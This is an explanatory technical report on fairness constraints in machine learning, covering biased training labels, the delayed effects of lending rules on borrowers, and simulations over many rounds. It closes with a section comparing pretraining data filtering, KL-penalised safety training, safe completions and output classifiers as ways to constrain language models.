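| Strong, unqualified | 300 | 100 | 300 |
| Weak, qualified | 300 | 100 | 50 |
| Weak, unqualified | 1,200 | 400 | 450 |

The records list only 200 of the 500 strong applicants in Group 2 as qualified, so a model trained for accuracy alone rejects everyone in Group 2.

Now require equal opportunity, measured on the same biased records. Rejecting everyone in Group 2 gives a true positive rate of zero, so the employer would have to reject everyone in Group 1 too, which is very costly. Accepting strong applicants from both groups passes: the rate is 1,200/1,500 in Group 1 and 200/250 in Group 2, or 80% in each. Evaluators overlooked qualified people at the same rate among strong and weak applicants, so the recorded rate is still correct. The numbers of errors are:

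| Rule | Errors against the records | Errors against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Accept strong applicants in Group 1 only | 850 | 1,100 |
| Accept strong applicants in both groups | 950 | 800 |
| Reject everyone | 1,750 | 2,000 |

The second rule has the fewest recorded errors of any rule that satisfies equal opportunity. The constraint appears to raise the error rate from 21% to 24% when the rules are tested on the records, but it actually lowers the rate from 27.5% to 20%.

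Blum and Stangl give the condition for this to work. Let r be Group 2's share of the data, η the share of people whose true outcome differs from the best prediction, and ν the share of qualified people in Group 2 who have the wrong label. Equal opportunity recovers the best classifier if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r × ((1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η) > 0

Here r = 0.25, η = 0.2 and ν = 0.5, so the left side is 0.40. If Group 2 made up 80% of the applicants, the left side would be negative, and the optimal rule under the constraint would be to reject everyone in both groups.

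Equalized odds rules out the best classifier in this example because the classifier's recorded false positive rate is 20% in Group 1 and 40% in Group 2. Blum and Stangl also consider demographic parity inadequate for mislabelled data, but it works here because the best classifier accepts half of each group and wrong labels do not change who is in the data. Demographic parity fails if qualified people from Group 2 are missing from the data, but equalized odds can succeed in that case.

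Reweighting the data is another remedy. Counting each recorded positive in Group 2 three times makes half of the group positive, as in Group 1, and ordinary training then accepts the strong applicants. Blum and Stangl show that reweighting can fail when some people are missing from the data and others have wrong labels, while an equal opportunity constraint still works under a similar condition.

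The theorem applies to the constraint whether or not it is imposed during training. An ordinary model would give strong applicants in Group 2 a score of 0.4 and weak ones 0.1. A developer could get the same rule by setting a threshold of 0.3 for Group 2 and 0.5 for Group 1, which is the approach the estimate-first argument recommends. This correction would fail only if the developer had the model's yes-or-no decisions without the scores, because the ordinary model rejects everyone in Group 2.

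The result also depends on the strong assumptions that base rates are equal, prediction errors are spread evenly, and labelling bias is unrelated to the strength of the application. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) relaxes some of them. It extends the result to any data distribution and any class of models, provided that the best classifier in the class is fair and robust and the bias meets certain conditions.

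### Tests with known bias

Researchers rarely know the true outcomes, so most tests simulate the bias. In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) built data modelled on COMPAS in which the true labels did not depend on the group, then biased the recorded labels. Fairer classifiers were less accurate when scored against the recorded labels but more accurate when scored against the true ones. *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* gives a theoretical argument for a similar conclusion.

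Wick and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed the truth was fair, which makes this result less surprising. It was still not guaranteed, because a random classifier is also fair. They note that enforcing fairness could reduce accuracy if the groups really do differ.

The student records in the benchmark by Defrance and colleagues, a small set of real data, support the simulation. Among models trained on the guessed results, fairer models were more accurate on the actual results. Methods with a better trade-off on the guesses did worse on the actual results, so a developer who chose between methods by their trade-off on the guesses, as is usual, would have picked the wrong one.

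A more recent test is less encouraging. *Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures* (2025) added label bias to a set of face photographs and compared ordinary training with several alternatives, including FairBatch, which adjusts the make-up of training batches to reduce unfairness. Accuracy was lower with FairBatch than with ordinary training, at 80.3% against 84.8% with less label bias and 72.1% against 77.0% with more. Biased test labels could make a fair method look inaccurate, but FairBatch also did not reduce the gap in acceptance rates, which does not depend on those labels.

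### Unrepresentative samples and rare groups

Training data can also be misleading when every label is correct, because the sample may contain too few successful people from one group. Wick and colleagues found that most fairness methods failed under this kind of selection bias, a result that *How to be fair?* (2024) also emphasizes.

The exception was a method that applied the constraint to a large set of unlabelled data. It adds the squared difference between the two groups' average predicted probabilities to the training loss. Unlabelled data is easier to collect, so it can represent the population better than the labelled sample does. The method improved both accuracy and fairness in the simulations, which were designed so that equal acceptance rates were correct.

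A constraint may also help by reducing overfitting, since it limits how closely a model can fit its training sample. This is one possible reason a penalty improved readmission predictions for black patients, and why some models trained with fairness methods had the best scores in Cruz and Hardt's study.

For rare groups, training to improve the worst group's result can work better than training to narrow the gap between groups. Zietlow and colleagues repeatedly checked which group had the lowest accuracy on held-out images and added synthetic training images for that group. With four groups, defined by gender and by whether the feature was present, accuracy in the worst group rose from 61.7% to 68.1%. The gap in true positive rates between men and women fell from 22.0 to 12.3 points, and overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%. With two groups, men and women, accuracy in the worst group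 rose by about 0.2 points and the gap in true positive rates grew slightly.

Where possible, collecting real data would be better than generating images. Zietlow and colleagues recommend repeatedly measuring each group's error on held-out data and gathering more examples from the group with the highest error.

### Tests to run on a constrained model

These checks require an unconstrained model for comparison, trained on the same data with the same type of algorithm and similar tuning. They also require test data that neither model has seen.

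1. **Error by group, before and after.** As with post-processing, report each group's true and false positive rates, along with its accuracy, to detect levelling down. Pay most attention to the accuracy of the worst group. A true positive rate alone can mislead, because a model that accepts everyone scores 100%.
2. **Ranking within each group.** Compare the area under the ROC curve. If it is unchanged, the constraint has probably only moved or distorted the scores, and thresholds or recalibration can correct that. If it fell, the model has lost information about that group.
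3. **Calibration by group.** Pfohl and colleagues fit a curve that predicts the real outcome rate from the score, then average the squared difference between the curve and the score. The plain average of the differences shows whether the model overstates or understates risk, but errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Fit a curve for each group, since a model can be calibrated overall and wrong for everyone.
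4. **Recovery of the unconstrained accuracy.** Unprocess the constrained model. If it is still less accurate than the ordinary one, training damaged it. For learned features, train a new classifier on the features and the group attribute together.
5. **Repeated training.** Train both models several times with different random seeds or data splits, as Pfohl and colleagues did on two of their databases. A difference of one point from a single run may be chance.
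6. **A sample with trustworthy outcomes.** Every check above can give the wrong answer if the labels are biased. In the hiring example, unprocessing the fair model on the recorded labels would bring back the rule that rejects everyone in Group 2.

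## Checking the effect on people over time

The measurements so far compare decisions with outcomes in a fixed set of data, but decisions also change people's circumstances. A borrower who repays a loan builds a better credit record, and one who defaults may struggle to borrow again. The delayed impact of a decision rule is the change it later causes in the people it is applied to. A constraint that equalizes decisions today can leave a disadvantaged group better or worse off a year later.

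### A model of one round of lending

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled a single round of lending. In group g, π_g(x) is the share of people with score x, and τ_g(x) is the fraction of those people who get a loan. A borrower with score x repays with probability ρ(x). Repayment earns the lender u₊ and raises the borrower's score by c₊, while default costs the lender u₋ and lowers the score by c₋. The lender's expected profit from a loan and the borrower's expected change in score are

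u(x) = ρ(x) × u₊ − (1 − ρ(x)) × u₋

Δ(x) = ρ(x) × c₊ − (1 − ρ(x)) × c₋

People who get no loan keep their scores, so the group's mean score changes by

Δμ_g = Σ over scores x of π_g(x) × τ_g(x) × Δ(x)

Suppose repayment raises a score by 75 points and default lowers it by 150, the values that Liu and colleagues used in their simulations. A loan then raises the borrower's score on average only if the chance of repayment is above 150/225, or about 67%. The lender from earlier sections, who earns 18 units on a repaid loan and loses 82 on a default, needs a chance above 82%. In a disadvantaged group of 100 people, the figures are:

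| People | Chance of repaying | Expected score change per loan | Lender's expected profit per loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.9 | +52.5 | +8 |
| 30 | 0.75 | +18.75 | −7 |
| 50 | 0.5 | −37.5 | −32 |

The 30 people in the middle row would benefit from a loan on average, but the lender would lose money on them.

### The outcome curve

If the lender always accepts the highest scores first, the acceptance rate alone determines the change in the group's mean score. Liu and colleagues call the graph of this relationship the outcome curve. In the example it passes through these points:

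| Share of the group that gets a loan | Change in mean score |
|---|---|
| 20% | +10.5 |
| 50% | +16.1 |
| 80% | +4.9 |
| 100% | −2.6 |

The curve rises while each additional loan helps the borrower on average, then falls. Without a constraint, the lender accepts the best 20%. Liu and colleagues use that point as the benchmark and divide the curve into regions:

- Relative improvement: the group does better than it would without a constraint. Here this happens at acceptance rates between 20% and 65%.
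- Relative harm: the group does worse than it would without a constraint, although its mean score may still rise. Here this happens below 20% and above 65%.
- Active harm: the group's mean score falls. Here this happens above about 93%.

### When constraints help and when they harm

Liu and colleagues assume that any loan with a positive expected profit also raises the borrower's expected score. An unconstrained lender then never causes active harm, because it accepts only people whose scores rise on average. The assumption is reasonable for ordinary loans, where a default costs the lender the principal and a repayment earns only interest. It would fail for a lender whose interest rates were high enough to break even at a 60% chance of repayment, because that lender would profit from some borrowers whose scores fell on average.

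Demographic parity and equal opportunity can both lead to any point on the curve, from the best outcome to active harm. The size of the groups matters a great deal. Suppose everyone in the other group has a 95% chance of repaying, which earns the lender 13 units per loan. Under each constraint the lender picks the most profitable rule, with these results for the disadvantaged group:

| Disadvantaged group's share of applicants | Demographic parity: acceptance rate and score change | Equal opportunity: acceptance rate and score change |
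|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100%, −2.6 | 100%, −2.6 |
| 25% | 100%, −2.6 | 50%, +16.1 |
| 40% | 50%, +16.1 | 50%, +16.1 |
| 70% | 20%, +10.5 | 20%, +10.5 |

If the disadvantaged group is small, the lender would rather make bad loans to a few of its members than turn away many profitable customers in the other group. If that group is large, the lender meets the constraint by rejecting most of the other group, and the disadvantaged group gains nothing.

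Equal opportunity is the safer constraint in the second row, but Liu and colleagues also found cases where it causes harm and demographic parity brings improvement. They proved that equal opportunity is better at avoiding active harm when three conditions hold. The two groups' score distributions must have the same shape, with one shifted lower. The chance of repayment must rise linearly with the score, and lending to everyone above the disadvantaged group's average must raise that group's mean score.

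Equal opportunity can even reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. Suppose 40% of that group repay with probability 0.95 and the rest with probability 0.1, while half of the other group repay with probability 0.95 and half with probability 0.7. Without a constraint, the lender accepts 40% of the disadvantaged group and 50% of the other. Those loans reach 86% of the disadvantaged group's repayers but only 58% of the other group's. If the groups are the same size, the most profitable way to equalize these true positive rates is to lower the disadvantaged group's acceptance rate to about 27%. Its mean score then rises by 17 points instead of 25.5. Liu and colleagues trace this effect to high inequality within the disadvantaged group. Under demographic parity, a lender never lends less to the group with the lower initial acceptance rate than it would without a constraint.

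### Simulations with real credit scores

Liu and colleagues applied the model to the 301,536 credit scores from the 2016 profit study. They included only white and black borrowers and set their population shares at 82% and 18%. They used the data to estimate each group's chance of repayment at every score, and tried two ratios of the lender's loss to its profit.

At a ratio of 4, which puts the lender's break-even point at 80%, demographic parity caused active harm, meaning that the expected mean score of black borrowers fell. Equal opportunity and unconstrained lending both raised it by similar amounts. At a ratio of 10, with a break-even point of 91%, neither constraint caused active harm. A lender that cautious approves few loans, so a constraint can increase lending further and still help borrowers.

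The repayment data are real, but the score changes of +75 and −150 are assumptions. The data count defaults on any account, which are far more common than defaults on a new loan. The simulation therefore attributes to the loan many defaults that would have happened anyway, and may overstate the harm from additional lending. It also leaves out any harm from being refused a loan.

### Underestimated scores and direct targets

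The case for a constraint is stronger if the lender underestimates a group. Liu and colleagues proved that a lender who systematically underestimates the disadvantaged group's scores accepts too few of its members, with or without demographic parity. The same is true under equal opportunity if the errors meet an extra condition. In the example, suppose the lender believes the best 20 people have an 80% chance of repaying, when the true figure is 90%. It then lends to nobody in the group, and the mean score does not change. Any constraint that raises the acceptance rate is now an improvement as long as the rate stays below 93%. With correct scores, the rate had to be between 20% and 65%.

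A lender with a good model of outcomes could also try to improve them directly. Liu and colleagues suggest maximizing the disadvantaged group's score gain within a budget for lost profit. The solution is again a threshold. The lender accepts people up to the peak of the outcome curve or until the budget runs out, whichever comes first. In the example, the peak is at 50%, and each loan to the middle 30 people costs 7 units. With a budget of 210 units, the lender can accept all 30, which raises the mean score by 16.1 points. With 70 units, it can accept 10 of them, which raises the mean by 12.4 points.

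This approach does not depend on the other group, so it cannot lead to careless lending just because the other group is large. But it requires reliable estimates of how loans affect borrowers, which few lenders have.

### Whether the method matters

The delayed-impact results apply to a decision rule regardless of how the developer produced it. If training under a constraint and adjusting thresholds lead to the same decisions, they have the same effect on borrowers.

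Liu and colleagues also studied a penalized version, in which the lender maximizes

U(τ) − λ × Φ(gap between the groups)

where U is total profit and Φ is a convex penalty. The best rules are still thresholds. As λ grows, they move from the unconstrained rule to the fully constrained one, so a soft penalty carries the same risks as a strict constraint, to a lesser degree.

The two methods can affect people differently if training changes how the model ranks them. At any acceptance rate, accepting the people with the highest scores first is best for both the lender and the group, as long as profit and score gains rise with the score. A constrained model that no longer ranks people this way produces worse outcomes at the same acceptance rate. In the example, lending to the best 50% raises the mean score by 16.1 points, while lending to a random 50% lowers it by 1.3. Outcomes also worsen when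 decisions are randomized, as equalized odds often requires, and when blind models favor people because of proxies.

### What happens over many rounds

A single round leaves out how people and lenders respond to each other. *ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020) describes simulations in which D'Amour and colleagues at Google extended the lending model to many rounds. A lender that enforced equal opportunity lent too much to the disadvantaged group, and the gap in credit scores became wider than under a lender that only maximized profit. But the disadvantaged group received many more loans. Whether the group was better off depends on whether access to credit or the average score matters more.

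The simulations also showed that a lender can equalize true positive rates in every round and still have unequal rates overall. Suppose a lender approves 50% of repayers in both groups in the first year and 90% in the second. If one group has 100 repayers in the first year and 300 in the second, its overall rate is 80%. If the other has 300 in the first year and 100 in the second, its overall rate is 60%. An auditor should look at both the yearly and the combined figures.

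Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, studied where repeated decisions eventually lead. In their model, each decision changes a person's chance of being qualified in the next round. If α is the share of a group that is qualified now, the share in the next round is

α × (chance that a qualified person stays qualified) + (1 − α) × (chance that an unqualified person becomes qualified)

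Acceptance may give people resources or encouragement, which Zhang and colleagues call the "leg-up" effect, or it may reduce their motivation to stay qualified. Suppose qualified people have a 90% chance of staying qualified after acceptance and a 70% chance after rejection, while unqualified people have a 50% chance of becoming qualified after acceptance and a 30% chance after rejection. The first row below shows the share of the group that is qualified in the long run. The second row shows that share when the probabilities for acceptance and rejection are swapped.

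| Effect of acceptance | Strict rule: accepts 80% of qualified and 20% of unqualified people | Lenient rule: accepts 90% and 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Leg-up | 71% | 76% |
| Less motivation | 64% | 60% |

A constraint that makes the rule more lenient for one group can therefore raise or lower that group's long-run qualification. Zhang and colleagues proved results for three situations, assuming that the process has only one equilibrium:

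- Groups that would become equally qualified without a constraint: demographic parity and equal opportunity both break this equality if equally qualified people have different features in the two groups.
- Groups that have the same features but respond differently to decisions: both constraints narrow the gap in qualifications if the leg-up effect dominates, and can widen it if the motivation effect does.
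- Groups that respond in the same way, but where unqualified people in one group tend to have lower scores: if the leg-up effect dominates and accepting qualified people is profitable enough, equal opportunity narrows the gap. Demographic parity either narrows it or reverses which group is behind.

Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2018), in *From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality*, reached similar conclusions about demographic parity. They found that it can break an equality that would have arisen naturally and can leave the groups less qualified than before. In some cases, however, it increases the institution's utility.

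In simulations with the same credit scores and a leg-up effect, Zhang and colleagues found that demographic parity generally led to more equal repayment rates than equal opportunity. Liu and colleagues made a different assumption about defaults, so the two studies' results do not necessarily conflict. In their lending model, a loan helps people who repay and hurts people who default, whereas Zhang and colleagues assumed in these simulations that acceptance helps both. Zhang and colleagues describe mixed effects as less predictable, and their theorems do not cover them. The choice between the two constraints therefore depends on how a loan affects someone who cannot repay it, which neither study measured.

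The long-run outcome may not be stable either. In simulations based on the COMPAS data, the reoffending rate kept oscillating in 29% of the settings where incarceration reduced later reoffending.

In Zhang and colleagues' model, if the leg-up effect dominates, a lender can also raise both groups' long-run qualifications by setting thresholds below the most profitable fair ones. Direct help, such as supporting borrowers after they receive a loan, raises qualifications whichever effect dominates. If the two groups respond to decisions very differently, no choice of thresholds can make them equal, and direct help is the only option left.

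### When a fairer rule is better for the lender too

Static comparisons usually show that fairness costs the lender something. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, asked whether this remains true once the population has responded. They considered the rules that minimize

(1 − λ) × lender's loss + λ × unfairness

on existing data, for every weight λ from 0 to 1. They then let each rule change people's scores for one round and measured its loss and unfairness again on the population it had produced. A fairer rule dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one.

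The result depends on people near the lender's break-even point. Suppose repaying a loan raises a person's chance of repaying the next one by 8 points, and anyone who defaults is refused next time. The lender from the example then expects the following profits, compared with zero if it rejects the person both times:

| Chance of repaying now | Profit from the first loan | Expected profit from the next loan |
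|---|---|---|
| 82% | 0 | +6.6 |
| 80% | −2 | +4.8 |
| 75% | −7 | +0.8 |

An applicant at 82% is worth nothing to the lender today but becomes a good customer after repaying. Valdrighi and colleagues proved that if accepting such people in the disadvantaged group makes them less costly to the lender, on average, than rejecting them does, then some fairer rule dominates every rule that puts a low enough weight on fairness. In that case, ignoring fairness is a poor choice even for the lender.

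The theorem applies most directly to Rawlsian fairness, where the goal is to improve results for the worse-off group without ever lowering either group's acceptance rate. Under egalitarian fairness, the goal is to close the gap between the groups, as in demographic parity. This may mean rejecting more people from the advantaged group, in which case the lender loses future good customers from that group. A fairer rule then dominates only if the gain from the disadvantaged group exceeds that loss and the disadvantaged group does not overtake the other.

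Valdrighi and colleagues tested this on the credit scores of white and black borrowers. They assumed that default lowers a score by 150 points and rejection lowers it by 50, and varied the gain from repayment. With Rawlsian fairness, the results were:

| Score gain from repayment | Fairer rules dominate every weight below about | Threshold for black applicants falls from about 655 to about |
|---|---|---|
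| 37.5 points | 0.09 | 620 |
| 75 points | 0.19 | 580 |
| 150 points | 0.27 | 550 |

The threshold for white applicants did not change. The penalty for rejection does not cause these results, because a rejected person stays rejected in this model whether or not their score falls. With egalitarian fairness and a gain of 75 points, the lender did best with no weight on fairness. White applicants were the large majority, and the lender lost more by rejecting some of them than it gained from black applicants.

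The comparison counts the lender's loss only after the population has changed, leaving out the first round of loans. The loss on that round is tiny for people just below the break-even point, so the lender gains overall, but for people further below it can outweigh the later gain, as in the last row of the profit table above. Before lowering the threshold by 75 points, a lender should add up both rounds. The later gain also depends on keeping customers, since a borrower who builds a good record may take the next loan from a competitor.

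A lender can gain when applicants do not. Valdrighi and colleagues simulated an extreme case in which repayment never raises a score and default lowers it by 150. When they measured the lender's loss by accuracy, putting some weight on fairness seemed to help the lender, even though black applicants became less qualified. Defaults lowered these applicants' scores, so more of the later rejections were correct. The apparent improvement disappeared when they counted only profits and losses on loans made. An evaluation of delayed impact should therefore report applicants' outcomes alongside the model's accuracy.

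Together with the outcome curve, these results suggest a useful range of acceptance rates. Lowering the threshold from the lender's break-even repayment probability (82% here) toward the borrower's (67%) reduces the lender's immediate profit but helps borrowers on average. Full demographic parity can push lending beyond that range.

*Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026) calls the people in this range "investment candidates". It defines fairness as a limit on the gap between the groups' mean scores after the decisions, and the price of fairness as the largest share of profit a lender could lose by respecting that limit. In a single round, this price can approach 100% as the permitted gap shrinks, even if the groups start out almost identical.

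Over many rounds, a fairness constraint can cost a lender almost nothing. A lender that invests in everyone whose score it expects to rise loses money at first, but those borrowers eventually reach high scores and become profitable. The proof for ordinary lending needs strong assumptions. Everyone who gets a loan must already be very unlikely to default, and each success must cut that risk to a third of its previous level or less. The permitted gap must also be wide enough to allow for people who never get a loan. In a simulation with a million people and 100 rounds, the investment policy narrowed the gap and earned more than a policy that maximized immediate profit, even though the assumption about falling risk did not hold. The data were synthetic, and real lenders may not be able to absorb the early losses.

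Long-term studies also differ in what they try to equalize. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (Lear and Zhang, 2025) compares the total gain in qualifications that each group can expect over time. It splits the difference between groups into a direct effect of the decisions, a delayed effect through people's later circumstances, and a part due to the environment alone. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) criticizes most earlier work for measuring gaps in immediate predictions instead of later equity, and offers a lending simulator in which the population responds to the lender's decisions.

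### Revising the rule once outcomes arrive

None of these models can predict exactly how a lender's own borrowers will respond, so the lender should expect to revise its rule. Thresholds are easier to revise than a trained model because the lender can redraw each group's outcome curve from new repayment data and move the thresholds without retraining. Retraining may also change how the model ranks people, which makes it harder to tell whether a later change in outcomes came from the new acceptance rates or the new ranking. However, the lender needs a new model if the link between scores and repayment has changed, or if the law forbids separate thresholds.

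Both methods face the problem that a lender sees repayment only for the people it accepts. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) showed that this can badly mislead a lender that measures equal opportunity only among accepted applicants. Every repayer in the data has a loan, so the true positive rate is 100% in both groups and the gap between them is always zero.

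A common remedy is to predict the missing outcomes, but errors in these predictions also distort the gap. In the lending example at the start of this report, the true positive rates were 90% and 60%, and 40% of rejected applicants in each group would have repaid. If the lender's model predicts only 20% of rejected applicants in each group would have repaid, the measured rates become 95% and 75%. The measured gap is then 20 points instead of 30, even though the model makes the same error in both groups. The distortion is larger in the second group because the lender rejects more of its members.

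The lender needs some outcomes for people it would normally reject. Valdrighi and colleagues designed a learning method that encourages accepting some of these people and gives more weight to accepted people who resemble rejected ones. In partly simulated environments, it came close to the fairness and performance of a system that could see every outcome. Some people accepted this way may not be able to repay their loans, so a lender should limit the practice to applicants near the threshold. A randomized threshold rule already produces some of these data.

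People can also disappear from the data when they give up on applying. In *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues simulated applicants who stop applying after repeated unjust refusals or after seeing how lenders treat their peers. If the people a rule treats worst stop applying, the gap among the remaining applicants can shrink even though lending hasn't improved. A lender can watch for this by tracking how many people from each group apply and how many rejected applicants reapply.

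## Choosing where to put a safety constraint on a language model

The predictors discussed so far return a decision or a score, but a language model returns text. It writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking each from a probability distribution.

For a language model, safety training is a form of in-processing and an output filter is a form of post-processing. Developers can also use pre-processing by removing dangerous material from the training text.

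### Filtering the pretraining data

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of documents. If the documents never mention a fact, the model is unlikely to learn it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether this could keep a model from learning biology that might help someone build a weapon. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering, on 550 billion tokens each. Their filter has two stages:

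1. A keyword search looks for terms taken from 24,453 documents on risky biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the dataset. About 92% of documents pass at this point.
2. A small language model, fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents, reads the rest and removes those it classifies as dangerous.

The second filtering stage used 0.83% as much computation as training the model. A stricter filter skips this stage and removes every document the keyword search finds, which was 8.4% of the main dataset. Both versions of the filtered model used the stricter filter for most of pretraining. In the final phase, adding the second stage cut the share of documents removed from 9.4% to 5.0%.

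On one test of risky biology, the filtered models did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss in common-sense reasoning or in general knowledge outside biology. On a multiple-choice test, the filtered models still showed some knowledge of risky biology. Circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous topics, suppressed that knowledge slightly better.

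The main advantage of filtering is that its effect lasts. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further on ordinary Wikipedia text, as a company might when adapting a model to its needs, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models still lacked the removed knowledge. They also resisted relearning it during 10,000 steps of training on that subject.

Filtering does not stop a model from using dangerous facts that appear in its prompt, such as in a retrieved document. Circuit breaking helped with this, so the two methods complement each other. Filtering also seems unsuited to general tendencies such as toxicity. Earlier researchers who removed toxic text from pretraining data sometimes got models that were less robust after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, but not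 for behaviour that requires no particular facts. They tested fairly small models without chat training, so it is uncertain how well filtering works at the scale of leading models.

### What safety training aims for

Safety training usually has two stages. The developer first fine-tunes a pretrained model on examples of good answers. The model then writes answers to many requests, a reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores can reflect the judgments of people or of another AI model that applies written rules.

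If training pursued only the reward, the model could lose abilities it learned in pretraining. Developers therefore often add a penalty for moving away from the base model, meaning the model as it was before reinforcement learning. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the objective as

J(q) = E[r(y)] − β × KL(q ‖ a)

Here a(y) is the probability that the base model gives answer y, q(y) is the probability after training, and r(y) is the reward. E[r(y)] is the average reward of the trained model's answers, and β sets how much staying close to the base model matters. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures the distance between the two models:

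KL(q ‖ a) = Σ over answers y of q(y) × log(q(y) / a(y))

It is zero if the models are identical and positive otherwise. The best possible trained model has a simple form, which *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives:

q*(y) = a(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best solution, substitute a(y) = Z × q*(y) × exp(−r(y) / β) into the objective. The rewards cancel, leaving

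J(q) = β × log Z − β × KL(q ‖ q*)

The first term does not depend on q, and the second is largest when q equals q*. Ideal training therefore reweights the base model's probabilities by the exponentiated reward. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) explains this as a Bayesian update, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

### A filter and a penalty compared

Suppose the base model gives one of three answers to a request, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the third is forbidden. If a perfect filter discards forbidden answers and samples from the model again, the first two answers end up with probabilities of 0.6/0.9 = 2/3 and 0.3/0.9 = 1/3.

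Suppose the developer instead trains the model with a reward of zero for the allowed answers and a penalty of 3β for the forbidden one. Training multiplies the forbidden answer's probability by exp(−3), or about 0.05, which gives 0.005. The three numbers now add up to 0.905, and dividing each by that total gives the third row below. The other penalties work the same way.

| | First answer | Second answer | Forbidden answer |
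|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| Training, penalty of β | 0.640 | 0.320 | 0.039 |
| Training, penalty of 3β | 0.663 | 0.331 | 0.006 |
| Training, penalty of 5β | 0.666 | 0.333 | 0.001 |
| Perfect filter that resamples | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 |

The first answer stays twice as likely as the second under both methods, so neither method changes the relative probabilities of allowed answers. As the penalty grows, training approaches the filter's result, much as adjusting an ideal score matches the best constrained classifier. A penalty of 3β has the same effect as a filter that misses about 5% of forbidden answers, since exp(−3) ≈ 0.05.

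The two methods differ more when the base model strongly prefers the forbidden answer. If it gives that answer 99.9% of the time, a penalty of 3β only lowers the figure to about 98%. Lowering it to 1% takes a penalty of about 11.5β. A perfect filter still blocks every forbidden answer, but it has to discard 999 answers, on average, to find one it can show. In practice, a filter usually stops the answer and the user gets nothing, whereas a well-trained model can offer something useful instead.

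Real training also falls short of the ideal solution. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference in practice compared with stopping training early. More importantly, the formula assumes that every possible answer to every request gets the right reward, but real training covers only a sample of requests, and the model has to generalize to the rest. A real filter also makes mistakes in recognizing forbidden answers. The choice between training and filtering therefore depends less on the mathematics than on how well the training generalizes and how accurate the filter is.

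### From refusals to safe completions

Developers long trained models to either answer a request fully or refuse it. In the OpenAI paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) found that this training generalizes poorly because it teaches the model to judge the user's apparent intent. For example, OpenAI's o3 model could answer one request and refuse another for the same information. A yes-or-no choice also works poorly in biology and cybersecurity, where a general explanation may be harmless but detailed instructions are not.

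Their alternative, safe completions, trains the model to judge its own answer. In the first stage, the model learns three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. In the second stage, each answer gets a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

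r = h × s

A response can earn helpfulness points by doing what the user asked or by offering a good alternative. Suppose four possible responses to a question about a hazardous chemical get these scores:

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| General explanation with one borderline detail | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| General explanation | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
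| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The general explanation gets the highest reward. If the reward were the sum of the two scores, detailed instructions would get 1.0, almost as much as the bare refusal's 1.1. When the scores are multiplied instead, no amount of helpfulness can make up for a serious violation.

Yuan and colleagues compared the two approaches in a controlled experiment, with two models that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which used safe completions but differed in many other ways. Outside reviewers judged answers to 2,000 real user requests related to illegal activity, without seeing OpenAI's policy:

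| Model | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful than its counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled experiment, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled experiment, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 (refusal training) | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking (safe completions) | 90% | 56% |

The controlled experiment is the better evidence. It shows a large gain in helpfulness and about the same level of safety. The remaining failures were also less serious, as reviewers rated a third fewer answers clearly unsafe. In a separate automated test on 620 biology requests, 15% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 43% of o3's.

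The improvement did not extend to openly malicious requests about illegal activity, where the model trained on safe completions did slightly worse than the refusal-trained one, though Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were mostly minor. On malicious requests in general, the safe-completion model's automated helpfulness score rose by more than one point on a four-point scale, but part of this increase comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score and safety advice a higher one.

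*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that trains models to explain a refusal and suggest safer options. Its own method adjusts a model's internal activity as the model generates text, without changing its training, so this approach lies between safety training and an output filter.

### What output filters cost

An output filter has to decide whether an answer is harmful, so it is itself a classifier with a threshold. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, described a system that Anthropic built to block information about weapons of mass destruction. It works as follows:

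1. The developers write a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content that are allowed and forbidden. For chemistry, explaining household chemicals is allowed and purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden.
2. A language model generates example requests and answers for each category.
3. Software varies the examples, for instance by translating or paraphrasing them.
4. The developers fine-tune one classifier to check requests and another to check answers.
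5. While the main model writes, the answer classifier updates its estimate at each token that the full answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes the threshold, the system stops the answer.

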